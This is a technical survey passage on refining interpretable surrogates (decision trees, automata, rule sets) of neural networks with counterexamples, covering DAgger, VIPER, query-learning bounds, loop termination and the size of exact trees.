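Incremental learning can revise a whole tree instead of patching one part of it. Paul Utgoff's ID5R algorithm, from 1989, updates a decision tree one example at a time. Every node keeps counts that show how well each feature would separate the examples that have reached it. If a new example makes another feature the best choice, ID5R moves the test on that feature up to the node and rearranges the branches below. It ends with the same tree that ID3, a standard batch learner of the time, would have built from all the examples at once.

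ID5R is therefore a way to refit with less computation. A single counterexample can still change the test at the root, and the resulting tree has the same strengths and weaknesses as one that a batch learner rebuilt from scratch.

### A tree that splits only when contradicted

*Teaching a Tree to Recover* (Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson, 2026) describes a recent local method. The source network is a language model, GPT-6 Luna, which supervises a simulated warehouse robot. The robot's own controller often stalls in front of obstacles missing from its map. Every two seconds the supervisor receives a report on the robot's situation and chooses whether to plan a new route, wait, turn, resume the old route, call a human or do nothing.

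The surrogate is a decision tree that learns while the robot drives:

1. A program reduces each report to thirteen features in a fixed order, such as how long the robot has been stopped and what is blocking its route.
2. If a trusted rule covers the report, the tree answers. Otherwise the language model does.
3. A new rule usually tests only the first three features. If the model later gives a different answer in a situation that the rule covers, the tree splits the rule at the first feature on which the two reports differ.
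4. If the model repeats its answer in a second episode, the tree trusts the rule.

The split in step 3 is a local patch. It leaves all other rules unchanged, and because the order of features is fixed, the upper part of the tree never has to change. But the search for counterexamples is weak, because the method stops querying the model about a rule once that rule is trusted. A trusted rule can therefore disagree with the model in some of the situations it covers without the disagreement being detected.

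Ceder and colleagues added a check that does not depend on the model's own assessment. After each episode, they re-ran the simulation with one of the supervisor's actions replaced by "do nothing". They counted the action as needed if the robot then failed or arrived clearly later, unnecessary if it arrived at about the same time, and harmful if it did better. They retired a rule once ten of its actions had been unnecessary or harmful and almost none had been needed.

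These are averages over three runs, except that the hand-written rules ran once. A layout counts as correct if the robot reaches its goal, or calls a human when there is no way through:

| Supervisor | Correct while learning (of 200) | Correct on unseen layouts (of 100) | Waits ordered while learning | Rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 197 | 95 | 148 | – |
| Tree with splitting only | 192 | 92 | 517 | 8 |
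| Tree whose teacher also sees past outcomes | 194 | 92.7 | 505 | 15 |
| Tree with replay and retirement | 198 | 94.7 | 351 | 30 |

The full method used the language model only 73 to 81 times in a run of 200 layouts. On another 20 layouts, the finished trees got 18.3 right on average without the model, while the model alone got 16.3. The trees probably did better because they answer at once, whereas the model's answers took effect about eight control cycles late. The score therefore measures how well a tree does the task rather than how closely it copies the model.

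Most of the benefit of retirement came from retiring one rule, which told the robot to wait whenever a moving obstacle was ahead. The language model had proposed this rule and kept confirming it. Most pedestrians would have cleared the route even if the robot hadn't waited, but waiting looked successful because they usually walked on and the robot could then continue. Waiting made the robot fail whole layouts when the obstacle had broken down permanently or time was short. In all three runs, the rule was retired at the sixth episode, after replays had shown that ten waits were unnecessary or harmful and none were needed.

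A loop that checks only for disagreements between the tree and its source network would have kept this rule, because both gave the same output. Keeping it is correct if the aim is a faithful copy. If the aim is a good controller, the loop also needs a test like the replay, and changing the tree to pass that test can make it less faithful to the network.

When the robot drove the same layout repeatedly, the model tended to give the same answer after a rule had been retired, and in two runs this added the retired rule back to the tree. The model's prompt included the record of earlier outcomes, but this was not enough to change its answer.

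### Pooling the data and retraining

The standard global method is DAgger (dataset aggregation). *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced it for controllers, whose outputs affect the inputs they receive next. A copy that makes a mistake can drift into states the original never visits and keep making mistakes there. If it errs with probability ε on the original's states, the extra loss over T steps can reach T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, this is 10, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not compound.

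DAgger therefore collects data where the copy goes:

1. Run the source network, record its actions and fit a surrogate to them.
2. Run the surrogate and label every state it visits with the action the network would have taken.
3. Add these states to the pool and retrain the surrogate on the whole pool.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and return the surrogate that does best on validation data.

The pool receives every visited state, including those where the surrogate and the source network agree, so the surrogate is retrained on what it already gets right as well as on its mistakes. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled networks into about 40,000 trees, linear formulas and small networks. On simple control tasks and simulated robots, DAgger, which collects data this way, did better than training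 only on states the source network had visited.

Ross and colleagues also prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of DAgger's surrogates has a loss of at most ε_N plus a term of order 1/T on the states it visits itself. Here ε_N is the lowest average loss that any single permitted surrogate achieves over the states from all N rounds. The result does not guarantee exact agreement, because ε_N stays large if no surrogate of the permitted size fits all the states.

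The proof requires a *no-regret* learner, one whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed choice. At least one round must then be no worse than the average. Retraining on the pool is no-regret when the loss is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), because the best fit then moves less and less as the pool grows.

Trees lack this property, because a small change in the data can produce a completely different tree. Suppose only two trees are allowed, A and B, and each errs on 10% of the states it visits but on none of the states the other visits. After A runs, B has the lower error on the pool, so the learner picks B. After B runs, the two are tied, and if the learner breaks ties in favour of A, the cycle starts again. Each tree is wrong on about 5% of the pool, so the guarantee, if it applied, would imply a tree with about 5% error on its own states. But both trees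 have 10% error on their own states, so the loop stays at 10% however long it runs.

### VIPER's weights

VIPER applies DAgger to decision trees in spite of this. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't carry over and retrain with the greedy learner CART as a heuristic. What they add is a weight for each state s:

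weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum taken over all actions a.

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the network takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy, and V(s) is the expected total reward if it follows that policy from the start. The weight is therefore the expected reward lost by taking the worst action in s. VIPER draws a new training set from the pool with probabilities proportional to these weights.

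In the video game Pong, for example, the best action might be worth 0.90 and the worst 0.89 when the ball is far away, which gives that state a weight of 0.01 (the numbers here are invented). When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the best action might still be worth 0.90 but the worst −0.10, which gives a weight of 1. The second state therefore appears in the training data 100 times as often. A state's weight does not depend on whether the current tree gets that state right.

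Bastani and colleagues give an extreme example of why one might trade fidelity for reward. In a small maze, one copy differs from the source policy in a single state on its path and earns nothing, while another differs in almost every state and earns nearly the full reward. VIPER favors the second copy, so it can give up fidelity where mistakes barely reduce the reward.

In the VIPER paper's test on Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes to play perfectly, while DAgger needed one with 7,967. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues later compared trees of equal size on the original Atari version of Pong and found that the two methods performed about the same on average. They suggest several possible reasons for the different result, including that their trees could test the difference between two features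 and that they limited the number of leaves instead of the depth.

Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, compared VIPER with a simpler DAgger-style method on small trees. These are average rewards, where higher is better:

| Task | DAgger-style, depth 5 | VIPER, depth 5 | DAgger-style, depth 8 | VIPER, depth 8 | Neural network |
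|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 446 | 457 | 476 | 480 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −97 | −77 | −75 | −75 | −72 |
| LunarLander | −197 | −200 | −150 | −169 | 241 |

VIPER's only clear lead is on Acrobot at depth 5. On LunarLander, both methods perform so much worse than the network that the choice between them hardly matters.

The weights may still help on some tasks. In Kohler and colleagues' 2025 study, the weighted method did best on Atari games, though only about 400 of the 40,000 surrogates came from those games. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended VIPER to teams of agents, and defenders did better with its new weights than with weights closer to VIPER's. That experiment compares two sets of weights, so it shows that the choice of weights can matter but not that weighting beats no weighting.

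### How a refit can go wrong

**The rest of the data can outweigh a counterexample.** If a tree has room for only one more split, it will choose one that corrects twelve ordinary points over one that corrects the counterexample, so the counterexample stays misclassified. A search that always starts from the same place may return it again in the next round, and the loop makes no progress. If the loop adds another copy each time, the copies eventually outnumber the twelve points, which unintentionally gives the counterexample more weight.

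Some disagreements remain however often the tree is refitted, because it is too small to reproduce everything the network does. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports results for trees distilled with the 2024 method of Kohler and colleagues, under a size limit of 1,024. The trees matched their networks on most simple control tasks, but scored 5,023 against the network's 8,898 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and 1,815 against 3,917 on a simulated walking robot.

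**A refit can change the tree's shape.** Marton and colleagues note that changing a split near the top can alter the path of many inputs at once. If two features are almost equally good at the root, a handful of new points can make the learner choose the other one and rebuild everything below it. Bastani, Kim and Bastani extracted differing trees from one diabetes model, which shows that this happens easily.

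Growing a tree step by step can limit the damage. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) compared trees grown this way with trees whose nodes were all trained together. With enough nodes, the trees grown step by step came closer to the source network's rewards. However, a poor early split stays in the tree, as it does in TREPAN.

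Refitting can bring back errors that an earlier refit repaired. Each switch between trees A and B restores mistakes that the previous refit had removed, and the one-split lending tree cycles in the same way. A larger tree makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a greedy learner may use the extra splits elsewhere. DAgger and VIPER return the best surrogate from any round, which protects the final result but doesn't stop the cycling. Bastani and colleagues report reward and tree size but don't count how many repaired disagreements came back. Testing each new hypothesis on all earlier counterexamples would easily give that count.

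**Searching for counterexamples skews the data used for a refit.** Suppose a pool holds 1,000 random inputs, 10 of them from a region where the network behaves oddly, and a search adds 500 more from that region. The region now makes up 34% of the pool but only 1% of real inputs. A refit on this pool would choose a split that corrects 400 of the region's points over one that corrects 100 ordinary points, even though the first improves fidelity on real inputs by about 0.8 percentage points and the second by 10.

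DAgger has a milder version of this problem. Ross and colleagues warn that early surrogates make more mistakes and visit states that later ones never reach, and those states remain in the pool. They therefore let the expert take over some of the time in early rounds, but they report that the simplest version, in which the expert acts only in the first round, often works best. The distortion is likely to be worse when a solver or gradient search picks the inputs, because those inputs need not be states that a controller would reach.

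### Weights, nearby samples and hard constraints

Weighting the points can undo the distortion. If each of the 510 points in the odd region has a weight of 10/510, the region again makes up 1% of the data. But each counterexample then counts for about a fiftieth of an ordinary point, so the rest of the data outweigh it even more easily than before. In a tree of limited size, no weight both removes the distortion and keeps the counterexamples from being outweighed. Someone has to choose whether the surrogate should be right as often as possible or right about particular cases. VIPER weights each point by how serious a mistake there would be, and its mixed results suggest that this choice matters less than one might expect when trees are equally small.

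Sampling around the counterexample is often the better first step, because it gives the tree learner data on how far the disagreement extends. The loop draws more inputs from the same leaf or a small box, labels them with the network, and weights them so that the sampled region counts for its true share of inputs. In the two opening examples, this is enough to distinguish a misplaced threshold from an exception. The evidence for trees is indirect, because Bastani, Kim and Bastani got their small fidelity gains from extra samples that were not centred on counterexamples.

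The strictest remedy is to require every new hypothesis to agree with the network on all stored counterexamples, as program sketching does. Kang and colleagues impose a similar rule on patches. When an expert writes a new rule, the system checks it against all the stored cases that could reach it and have a different classification. If any satisfy the rule, the expert adds conditions until none do. The results seemed to depend less on the order of the cases than when each new rule had to exclude only one stored case, although Kang and colleagues did no statistical tests.

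Hard constraints prevent stored errors from returning, but they don't constrain nearby inputs, and the surrogate must be able to grow. In the one-split lending example, an exact solver would report that no tree meets the constraints, whereas ordinary refitting would keep cycling. If a greedy learner fails to satisfy the constraints, a suitable tree may still exist. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that even VIPER's trees, though much smaller than DAgger's, do not make the best use of their size.

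Refitting and patching can be combined. The natural order is to refit while the counterexamples come from misplaced boundaries, then patch the important exceptions that remain. Bastani and colleagues did this by hand on a simplified version of Pong. VIPER's repeated refits produced a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests. A solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. The source network did not have this fault. Bastani and colleagues added one node at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in that region, and the solver then proved in under five seconds that the patched tree never loses.

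## When must the loop stop, and when can it never stop?

With an exact oracle, the loop stops only when the hypothesis equals the source network. This can happen only if some permitted surrogate equals the network, and it also depends on how many candidates each counterexample rules out.

### A finite class that contains a match

There are at most about 9 × 10³³ decision trees with 15 splits on 30 yes/no features. Suppose one of them matches the network and the learner is *consistent*, meaning that every new tree gets all stored counterexamples right. The learner never proposes the same tree twice, because a rejected tree is wrong on the counterexample that refuted it, so it must find a match after finitely many rounds.

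This argument doesn't cover learners that may get stored counterexamples wrong, such as greedy tree learners. *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (Polgreen, Abboud and Kroening, 2020) uses a neural network to propose programs in a synthesis loop. Counterexamples nearly doubled the number of benchmark problems the loop solved, but it is not guaranteed to terminate.

Even for a consistent learner, a limit of 9 × 10³³ rounds is too high to be useful. Angluin described a much faster strategy in 1988. The learner keeps every candidate that fits the counterexamples so far, and its hypothesis gives each input the label that most of these candidates give it. When the hypothesis mislabels an input, at least half of the remaining candidates mislabel it too, and the learner discards them. A class of N candidates therefore allows at most log₂ N counterexamples, which is 112 for the trees above.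 However, the hypothesis is a vote among up to 9 × 10³³ trees, which nobody could compute or read.

For some classes, such as rule sets in which each rule has at most k conditions and concludes "yes", the vote is itself a readable member of the class. With 30 yes/no features and k = 2, there are 1,801 possible rules, counting the rule with no conditions. The learner starts with all of them, so its first hypothesis labels every input "yes". Whenever the oracle returns an input that the network labels "no", the learner deletes every rule that covers it. This removes at least one rule and never one that is true of the network, so the loop ends after at most 1,801 counterexamples. If the oracle returns an input that the network labels "yes" but no remaining rule covers, then no rule set of this kind matches the network.

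### Counterexamples as mistakes

*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) studies a learner that predicts labels one at a time and learns after each prediction whether it was right. This problem is almost the same as learning from equivalence queries. A learner that uses equivalence queries can predict with its current hypothesis until it makes a mistake, then treat that mistake as a counterexample. Conversely, a learner that makes at most M mistakes needs at most M + 1 equivalence queries, the last of which confirms the answer.

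Littlestone also found the best possible M, which is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on any learner. The opponent repeatedly picks an input, waits for the prediction and declares it wrong, and can continue as long as some candidate fits everything declared so far. The best M is now called the *Littlestone dimension* of the class, and an optimal learner never makes more mistakes than that. Majority voting is not always optimal, since for one class of nine functions it can make three mistakes where the best learner makes at most two.

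For example, if the rule is a threshold on a single number and there are 1,024 possible thresholds, the dimension is 10. The majority vote always proposes the middle remaining threshold, so each counterexample halves the range and 10 are enough. A consistent learner that always proposes the lowest remaining threshold could need 1,023.

If the threshold can be any real number, the dimension is infinite, and the loop may never end even though an exact match exists. Suppose the network outputs "yes" for inputs of 0.5 and above, and the learner sets its threshold at the lowest "yes" input it has seen, starting from 1. The oracle can return 0.75, then 0.625, then 0.5625, halving the gap to 0.5 each time without ever closing it. With 32-bit numbers, only about a billion thresholds are possible between 0 and 1, so majority voting needs at most 30 counterexamples.

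### The price of small hypotheses

Angluin (1990) proved in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that no learner can identify every DFA with a polynomial number of equivalence queries if it can ask no other kind of query and its hypotheses must be DFAs of polynomial size.

The proof uses strings of n blocks, each 2n bits long. Each target DFA has one secret position in the first half of each block, which can differ between blocks. It accepts a string if, in every block, the bit at the secret position equals the bit n places later. There are nⁿ such targets, and each needs at most 3n² + 2 states. For n = 100, there are 10²⁰⁰ targets with at most 30,002 states each.

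A hypothesis with up to three million states cannot keep track of all 2¹⁰⁰ possible half-blocks. In every block, it must confuse some pair of halves that differ in more than a quarter of their positions. This leaves the oracle with two possible answers:

- If the hypothesis rejects some string in which the two halves of every block are identical, the oracle returns that string. Every target accepts it, so the answer rules out none of them.
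- Otherwise, the hypothesis accepts a string in which the two halves of every block differ in more than a quarter of their positions. The oracle returns it with the label "reject". Fewer than (3/4)¹⁰⁰ of the targets accept this string, so the answer rules out less than one target in three trillion.

The learner may therefore need about three trillion counterexamples. Majority voting would need at most 664, but some of its hypotheses would have more than three million states. *On the Power of Equivalence Queries* (Gavaldà, 1994) proved a converse, that a polynomial number of queries is enough for every class in which an oracle cannot keep giving such uninformative answers.

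This obstacle matters less for networks, which can also answer membership queries. With these queries, L\* needs at most n − 1 counterexamples for a target with n states. Angluin notes that the result does not rule out PAC learning.

The loop can also need fewer queries when the oracle is less adversarial. Braverman and colleagues consider oracles that would choose counterexamples in the same way if the hypothesis and target were swapped, such as one that picks a disagreement at random or always returns the first in a fixed order. For any such oracle, some learner that proposes only hypotheses from the class needs an expected number of queries at most proportional to the Littlestone dimension. For the 10²⁰⁰ targets above, that dimension is at most 664. The theorem applies to finite classes and bounds only the number of queries, so computing the next hypothesis may still be impractical.

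In infinite classes, even random counterexamples may not guarantee a limit on the expected number of queries. Suppose the target marks a single whole number as positive. The Littlestone dimension is 1, but if large numbers are improbable enough, the oracle will nearly always return the learner's wrong guess instead of the target's number, so no single limit holds for every target. *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (2023) shows that a limit does exist for countable classes of finite dimension if the target is also drawn at random.

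### What kind of counterexample is enough?

In *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, Jha and Seshia (2015) ask which infinite classes of programs a synthesis loop can learn with different kinds of counterexample. Their learner receives a stream of inputs that the target accepts, together with counterexamples that its current hypothesis wrongly accepts. The loop succeeds if it eventually settles on the right program.

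When the inputs are whole numbers, an oracle that always returns the smallest counterexample is no more powerful than one that returns any counterexample. Only finitely many inputs are smaller than a given counterexample, so the learner can find the smallest one by testing them. This does not hold for real numbers. In the threshold example, the smallest counterexample is 0.5, which would end the loop at once.

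Limiting the size of counterexamples reduces what the loop can learn. If the oracle returns only counterexamples below some bound B, it can't help the learner distinguish "all numbers above i" from "all numbers above j" when i and j both exceed B. A search that tries only short strings has the same weakness, as in the parity case.

A third oracle returns only counterexamples smaller than the largest accepted input it has shown. This restriction hinders a learner that stores every example, but it can help one with limited memory. The oracle's answers depend on the examples it returned earlier, so the learner can use them to recover examples it no longer stores. A loop that patches its surrogate and discards old counterexamples has limited memory in this sense.

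For finite classes, Jha and Seshia also state a lower bound on the number of counterexamples, the *teaching dimension*. This is the number of labelled examples needed to single out whichever target in the class needs the most. The bound is false as stated for loops with an exact oracle, because the oracle's "yes" also gives the learner information. Suppose the target accepts either nothing or exactly one of a million inputs. Singling out "nothing" by examples takes all million of them, but a learner can propose "nothing" first and will see at most one counterexample. The bound does hold if the oracle can only test inputs, since proving this first hypothesis right would then take a million tests.

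Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, study a related loop that changes a model until it satisfies a specification on infinitely many inputs. They prove that the loop terminates for linear models and single ReLU neurons if the oracle always returns the worst violation. It may run forever if the oracle can return any counterexample. They could not determine whether it always terminates for whole networks with bounded inputs. But in their experiments, repair usually finished sooner with verifiers that returned the first violation they found than with those that searched for the worst one.

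### Exact recovery when the source is a tree

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) describes an attack that copies a decision tree or a random forest exactly. The attack queries an oracle that returns a *counterfactual*, the input nearest to the query that the source model puts in a different class. Companies may offer counterfactuals as explanations, for example to tell rejected applicants what would have changed the decision.

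The attack begins with the whole input space as one box:

1. It asks for the source model's class at the centre of the box.
2. It asks for the nearest input inside the box with a different class.
3. If there is one, the attack splits the box at the values where that input differs from the centre, and treats each part in the same way.
4. If there is none, the whole box has one class and becomes a leaf.

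In the example, the input space is a unit square. The first counterfactual for the centre (0.5, 0.5) is (0.5, 0.4), so the attack splits the square at x₂ = 0.4, which is one of the source tree's thresholds.

The final "none" for each box exactly answers an equivalence query about that box. The attack must end because the source model has finitely many thresholds and every split uses one of them. The attack also works on forests, since their predictions are also constant within boxes. In experiments on trees and forests, it reached perfect fidelity with far fewer queries than earlier methods based on counterfactuals.

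Meeting the guarantee can still take many queries. In the worst case, the source model's classes alternate like the squares of a chessboard. With nine thresholds on each feature, the attack makes up to 199 counterfactual queries for two features and about 20 billion for ten. Khouna and colleagues prove that no other method that repeatedly divides the space has a better worst-case query count relative to that of an attacker who knows the model in advance.

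### A border that no tree can match

The attack would never finish on a network with a slanted decision boundary. Suppose a network outputs "yes" when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, with both inputs between 0 and 1. Each leaf of a tree is a rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides, so the sides of finitely many leaves meet the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 1 at only finitely many points. The rest of the diagonal passes through the interiors of leaves, and each of those leaves contains inputs of both classes. Every finite tree therefore misclassifies some input, and an exact oracle always finds another counterexample.

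The tree can still get close. Cut the square into k vertical strips of equal width, and give each strip one threshold on x₂, halfway between the border's highest and lowest points in that strip. The disagreement in each strip consists of two triangles with legs of length 1/(2k), which have a total area of 1/(4k²). Over all k strips this adds up to

disagreement = 1/(4k), with 2k leaves.

So a tree with 50 leaves is wrong on 1% of inputs, one with 500 on 0.1%, and one with 5,000 on 0.01%. Each repair reduces the error, but some always remains, as with nesting depth in the parentheses experiment.

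More inputs make this much worse. Take a network that says "yes" when the last input exceeds 1 minus the average of the others, which is the same diagonal when there are two inputs. Cutting every input except the last into k intervals gives 2k^(d − 1) leaves for d inputs. These are the smallest trees of this form that disagree with the network on at most 1% of inputs:

| Inputs | Intervals per input | Leaves |
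|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 17 | 578 |
| 4 | 14 | 5,488 |
| 5 | 12 | 41,472 |
| 10 | 8 | about 268 million |

With ten inputs, halving the disagreement takes about 512 times as many leaves. But if the tree can test weighted sums of inputs, one split matches the network exactly for any number of inputs. The network is the same in both cases, so whether the loop can end depends on the form of the surrogate as well as the network.

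A sampling oracle will eventually accept a tree for the diagonal, but how soon depends on how fast its sample size grows. Suppose each counterexample adds one leaf and the tree stays as accurate as one with equal strips, so that it is wrong on a fraction 1/(2i) of inputs at the i-th query. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the schedule of da Silva and Yovine makes each sample about 69 inputs larger than the last. A full sample then contains more than 34 disagreements on average, whatever the tree's size, and the tree's chance of passing stays below one in a quadrillion at each query. Under the δ/(i(i + 1)) schedule, which gives the same guarantee with samples that grow more slowly, the loop would most likely stop with between 100 and 250 leaves.

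### Computers have only finitely many numbers

Arguably, no real network has infinitely many possible inputs. If its inputs are bounded and have finite precision, the network can be written as a finite table, so some tree matches it exactly. If the tree is allowed to grow and the learner stays consistent with past counterexamples, no counterexample can occur twice, so the loop must end.

If there are finitely many possible inputs and no counterexample repeats, the loop must stop, but it could take an extremely long time. Two 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0 and 1 have about 10¹⁸ possible combinations, which would take about 36,000 years to work through at a million counterexamples per second. A greyscale image of 784 pixels with 256 levels each has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible values.

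Some loops stop far short of this limit. For the diagonal, the relevant 32-bit numbers are 2⁻²⁴ apart, so about 17 million strips are enough for an exact match. But the tree would have about 34 million leaves, most of which would result from how the computer rounds numbers. Nobody could read a tree that size, even though the network's rule fits on one line.

### Settling for the best permitted surrogate

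*Agnostic* learning does not assume that any permitted surrogate matches the network. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen surrogate's error is at most a small amount above that of the best permitted surrogate. For example, if the best tree with ten leaves is wrong on 5% of inputs, the chosen tree should be wrong on at most slightly more than 5%.

The usual proof relies on the second sample-size bound given for TREPAC, which keeps every tree's error on the sample within ε of its true error. The true error of the tree with the lowest sample error is then at most 2ε above that of the best tree, because sampling can lower the chosen tree's measured error by at most ε and raise the best tree's by at most ε.

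Many more samples are needed without the assumption that some tree matches the network exactly. For the diagonal, there are roughly 10²⁰³ trees with 50 leaves and thresholds that are multiples of 0.001, and the best of them is wrong on about 1% of inputs. With δ = 0.05, choosing a tree at most one percentage point worse than the best takes about 9.4 million labelled inputs by this bound. If an exact match existed, about 47,000 would be enough to guarantee an error of at most 1%. These are worst-case figures, and a good tree learner would probably need far fewer inputs.

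The guarantee also depends on two conditions that refinement loops tend to violate. The inputs must come from one fixed distribution, so the tree can't be judged on a pool full of counterexamples. The learner must find the tree with the lowest error on the sample, which greedy learners can fail to do.

A loop that aims for the best permitted surrogate needs a different stopping rule. If every permitted tree is wrong on at least 5% of inputs, a test that allows at most 1% error will produce counterexamples indefinitely. It makes more sense to stop when the error on fresh random inputs no longer falls.

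### Why a limited surrogate goes round in circles

If there are finitely many permitted surrogates and none matches the network, an exact oracle refutes every one. A learner that never stops proposing hypotheses must therefore propose at least one of them infinitely often. Only a learner that tolerates mistakes on stored data can do this, because a consistent learner would run out of candidates and stop.

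The lending example, in which approval takes both income and collateral, is small enough to follow in full. With at most one split, the three best trees are each wrong about one kind of applicant. Suppose the learner stores a new copy of every counterexample, picks the tree with the fewest mistakes on the stored data, and settles ties in the order of the columns:

| Round | Mistakes: income | Mistakes: collateral | Mistakes: always reject | Tree proposed | Counterexample |
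|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | income | income only |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | income | income only |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | collateral | collateral only |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | always reject | both |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | income | income only |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | collateral | collateral only |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 2 | always reject | both |

From round 5 on, the same three trees repeat forever, and fidelity stays at 75%. If the learner stored each applicant only once, all three trees would stay tied at one mistake each, and the learner would propose the income tree in every round.

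The three trees can still be combined. At most one of them misclassifies any given applicant, so their majority vote matches the network on all four kinds of applicant. *Boosting*, a standard way of combining weak models, works on the same principle. It gives misclassified examples more weight, fits another small model and combines the models' outputs by vote. Combining the trees breaks the size limit, but here they have only two splits between them, as many as the smallest single tree that matches the network.

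## Does the surrogate stay readable as counterexamples accumulate?

Most repairs add a split, a state or an exception, and few remove one. Some of this growth is unavoidable because the network's behaviour is complicated, as was probably true of the email network, whose automaton had 134 states. Other growth occurs because the network follows a simple rule that the surrogate's language can only express at length. In the diagonal example, a single weighted sum replaced any number of rectangular leaves. The bracket automaton grew from 2 states to 53, probably for both reasons.

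### One condition or nineteen splits

Suppose a network outputs "yes" when at least three of its five yes/no inputs are true. A single neuron or a single m-of-n split can compute this. A tree that tests one input at a time has to continue until it has seen either three true inputs or three false ones. That can happen in 20 ways, so the tree has 20 leaves and 19 splits, whichever input it tests first.

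For an m-of-n condition in general, the smallest ordinary tree has C(n + 1, m) leaves, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A *decision diagram*, which is like a tree but lets branches merge again, only has to keep track of how many true and false inputs it has seen:

| Condition | m-of-n splits | Ordinary splits | If-then rules | Tests in a decision diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
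| 3-of-5 | 1 | 19 | 10 | 9 |
| 5-of-9 | 1 | 251 | 126 | 25 |
| 10-of-19 | 1 | 184,755 | 92,378 | 100 |

Vidal and Ferry likewise point out that trees can need exponentially many leaves to represent conditions that count features, while decision diagrams stay compact.

In a refinement loop, this kind of growth is easy to mistake for a sign that the network has many exceptions. Suppose the hypothesis for the 3-of-5 network has five splits and outputs the majority of the first three inputs. It agrees with the network on 26 of the 32 possible inputs (81.25%). The other six are spread over six different leaves, and correcting each one takes two or three more splits. Each correction could look like a rare exception, although the network applies the same 3-of-5 rule to every input.

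Refitting a large surrogate in another language can show why it is large. If it becomes much smaller, the old language was a bad fit. If it stays large in every language tried, the network's behaviour is probably complicated, though some untried language might still describe it briefly.

### How big an exact tree gets

Exact conversion shows how large a surrogate tree can get. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has a tree that matches it on all inputs. The tree tests whether each neuron is on, one by one. Each leaf stores a linear function, because the network's output is linear in the inputs for any fixed set of active neurons. With k neurons, the tree can have up to 2ᵏ leaves. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, describe a type of network that reaches this maximum, so 20 neurons can represent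 a tree with more than a million leaves.

Many on-off patterns of hidden units never occur. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) converts controllers into trees and leaves out every branch that no input can reach. Its bound on the number of nodes is polynomial in the width of the hidden layers, with an exponent equal to the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers. If a controller has two hidden layers, doubling their width multiplies the bound by 16 for two inputs, by 256 for four and by about a million for ten.

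Their smallest example has one hidden neuron and gives a tree with three leaves. The tree first tests whether an input is above 0, where the neuron switches on, and then whether it is above 0.001, where the controller's action changes. The action doesn't change at 0, so a single split at 0.001 would be enough. An exact conversion follows the network's internal computation, so the size of the tree can make the behaviour look more complicated than it is.

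Chang and colleagues wanted the trees for verification, not for reading. Checking that a controller reaches its goal was up to 21 times faster with the tree on one control task and up to twice as fast on another.

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, regard the full tree as intractable and build only the branches that training inputs reach. Each leaf contains at least one training input, so there are at most as many leaves as training inputs. However, a new input may produce an on-off pattern for which the tree has no path, and one must then be added. The splits are also hard to read, because each can involve every feature. Monke and colleagues call the trees "possibly too complex to understand" and use them to calculate how much each feature contributes.

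### Turning a forest into one tree

The best measurements of what exactness costs come from random forests, which are easier to analyse than networks. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, took forests of ten trees, each with at most eight leaves, and computed the smallest single tree that gives the same answer on every possible input. Finding that tree is NP-hard, but they managed it on six datasets. These are average numbers of leaves:

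| Dataset | Whole forest | Exact tree with least depth | Exact tree with fewest leaves | Least-depth tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 890.1 | 35.9 |
| Diabetes | 53.7 | 460.1 | 169.7 | 79.0 |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 450.9 | 214.6 | 21.5 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 46.7 | 119.9 | 37.1 | 31.2 |
| FICO (credit) | 47.3 | 71.3 | 39.2 | 15.8 |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 42.6 | 20.2 | 11.9 | 13.2 |

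On the last three datasets, the smallest exact tree has fewer leaves than the forest it replaces, so exactness does not always make a surrogate harder to read. On the breast cancer data, it has about fifteen times as many leaves as the forest. This is again partly a limit of the surrogate's language, because a forest classifies by vote, which amounts to an m-of-n condition on the outputs of its ten trees, and a single tree can need many leaves to express such a condition.

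The pruning step removed every split with no training input on one side. On the breast cancer data, this eliminated more than 98% of the leaves. Average accuracy over the six datasets fell only from 80.4% to 80.3%, so nearly all the removed leaves described the forest's behaviour on inputs unlike any in the data. Vidal and colleagues did not report how often the pruned trees still agreed with the forests.

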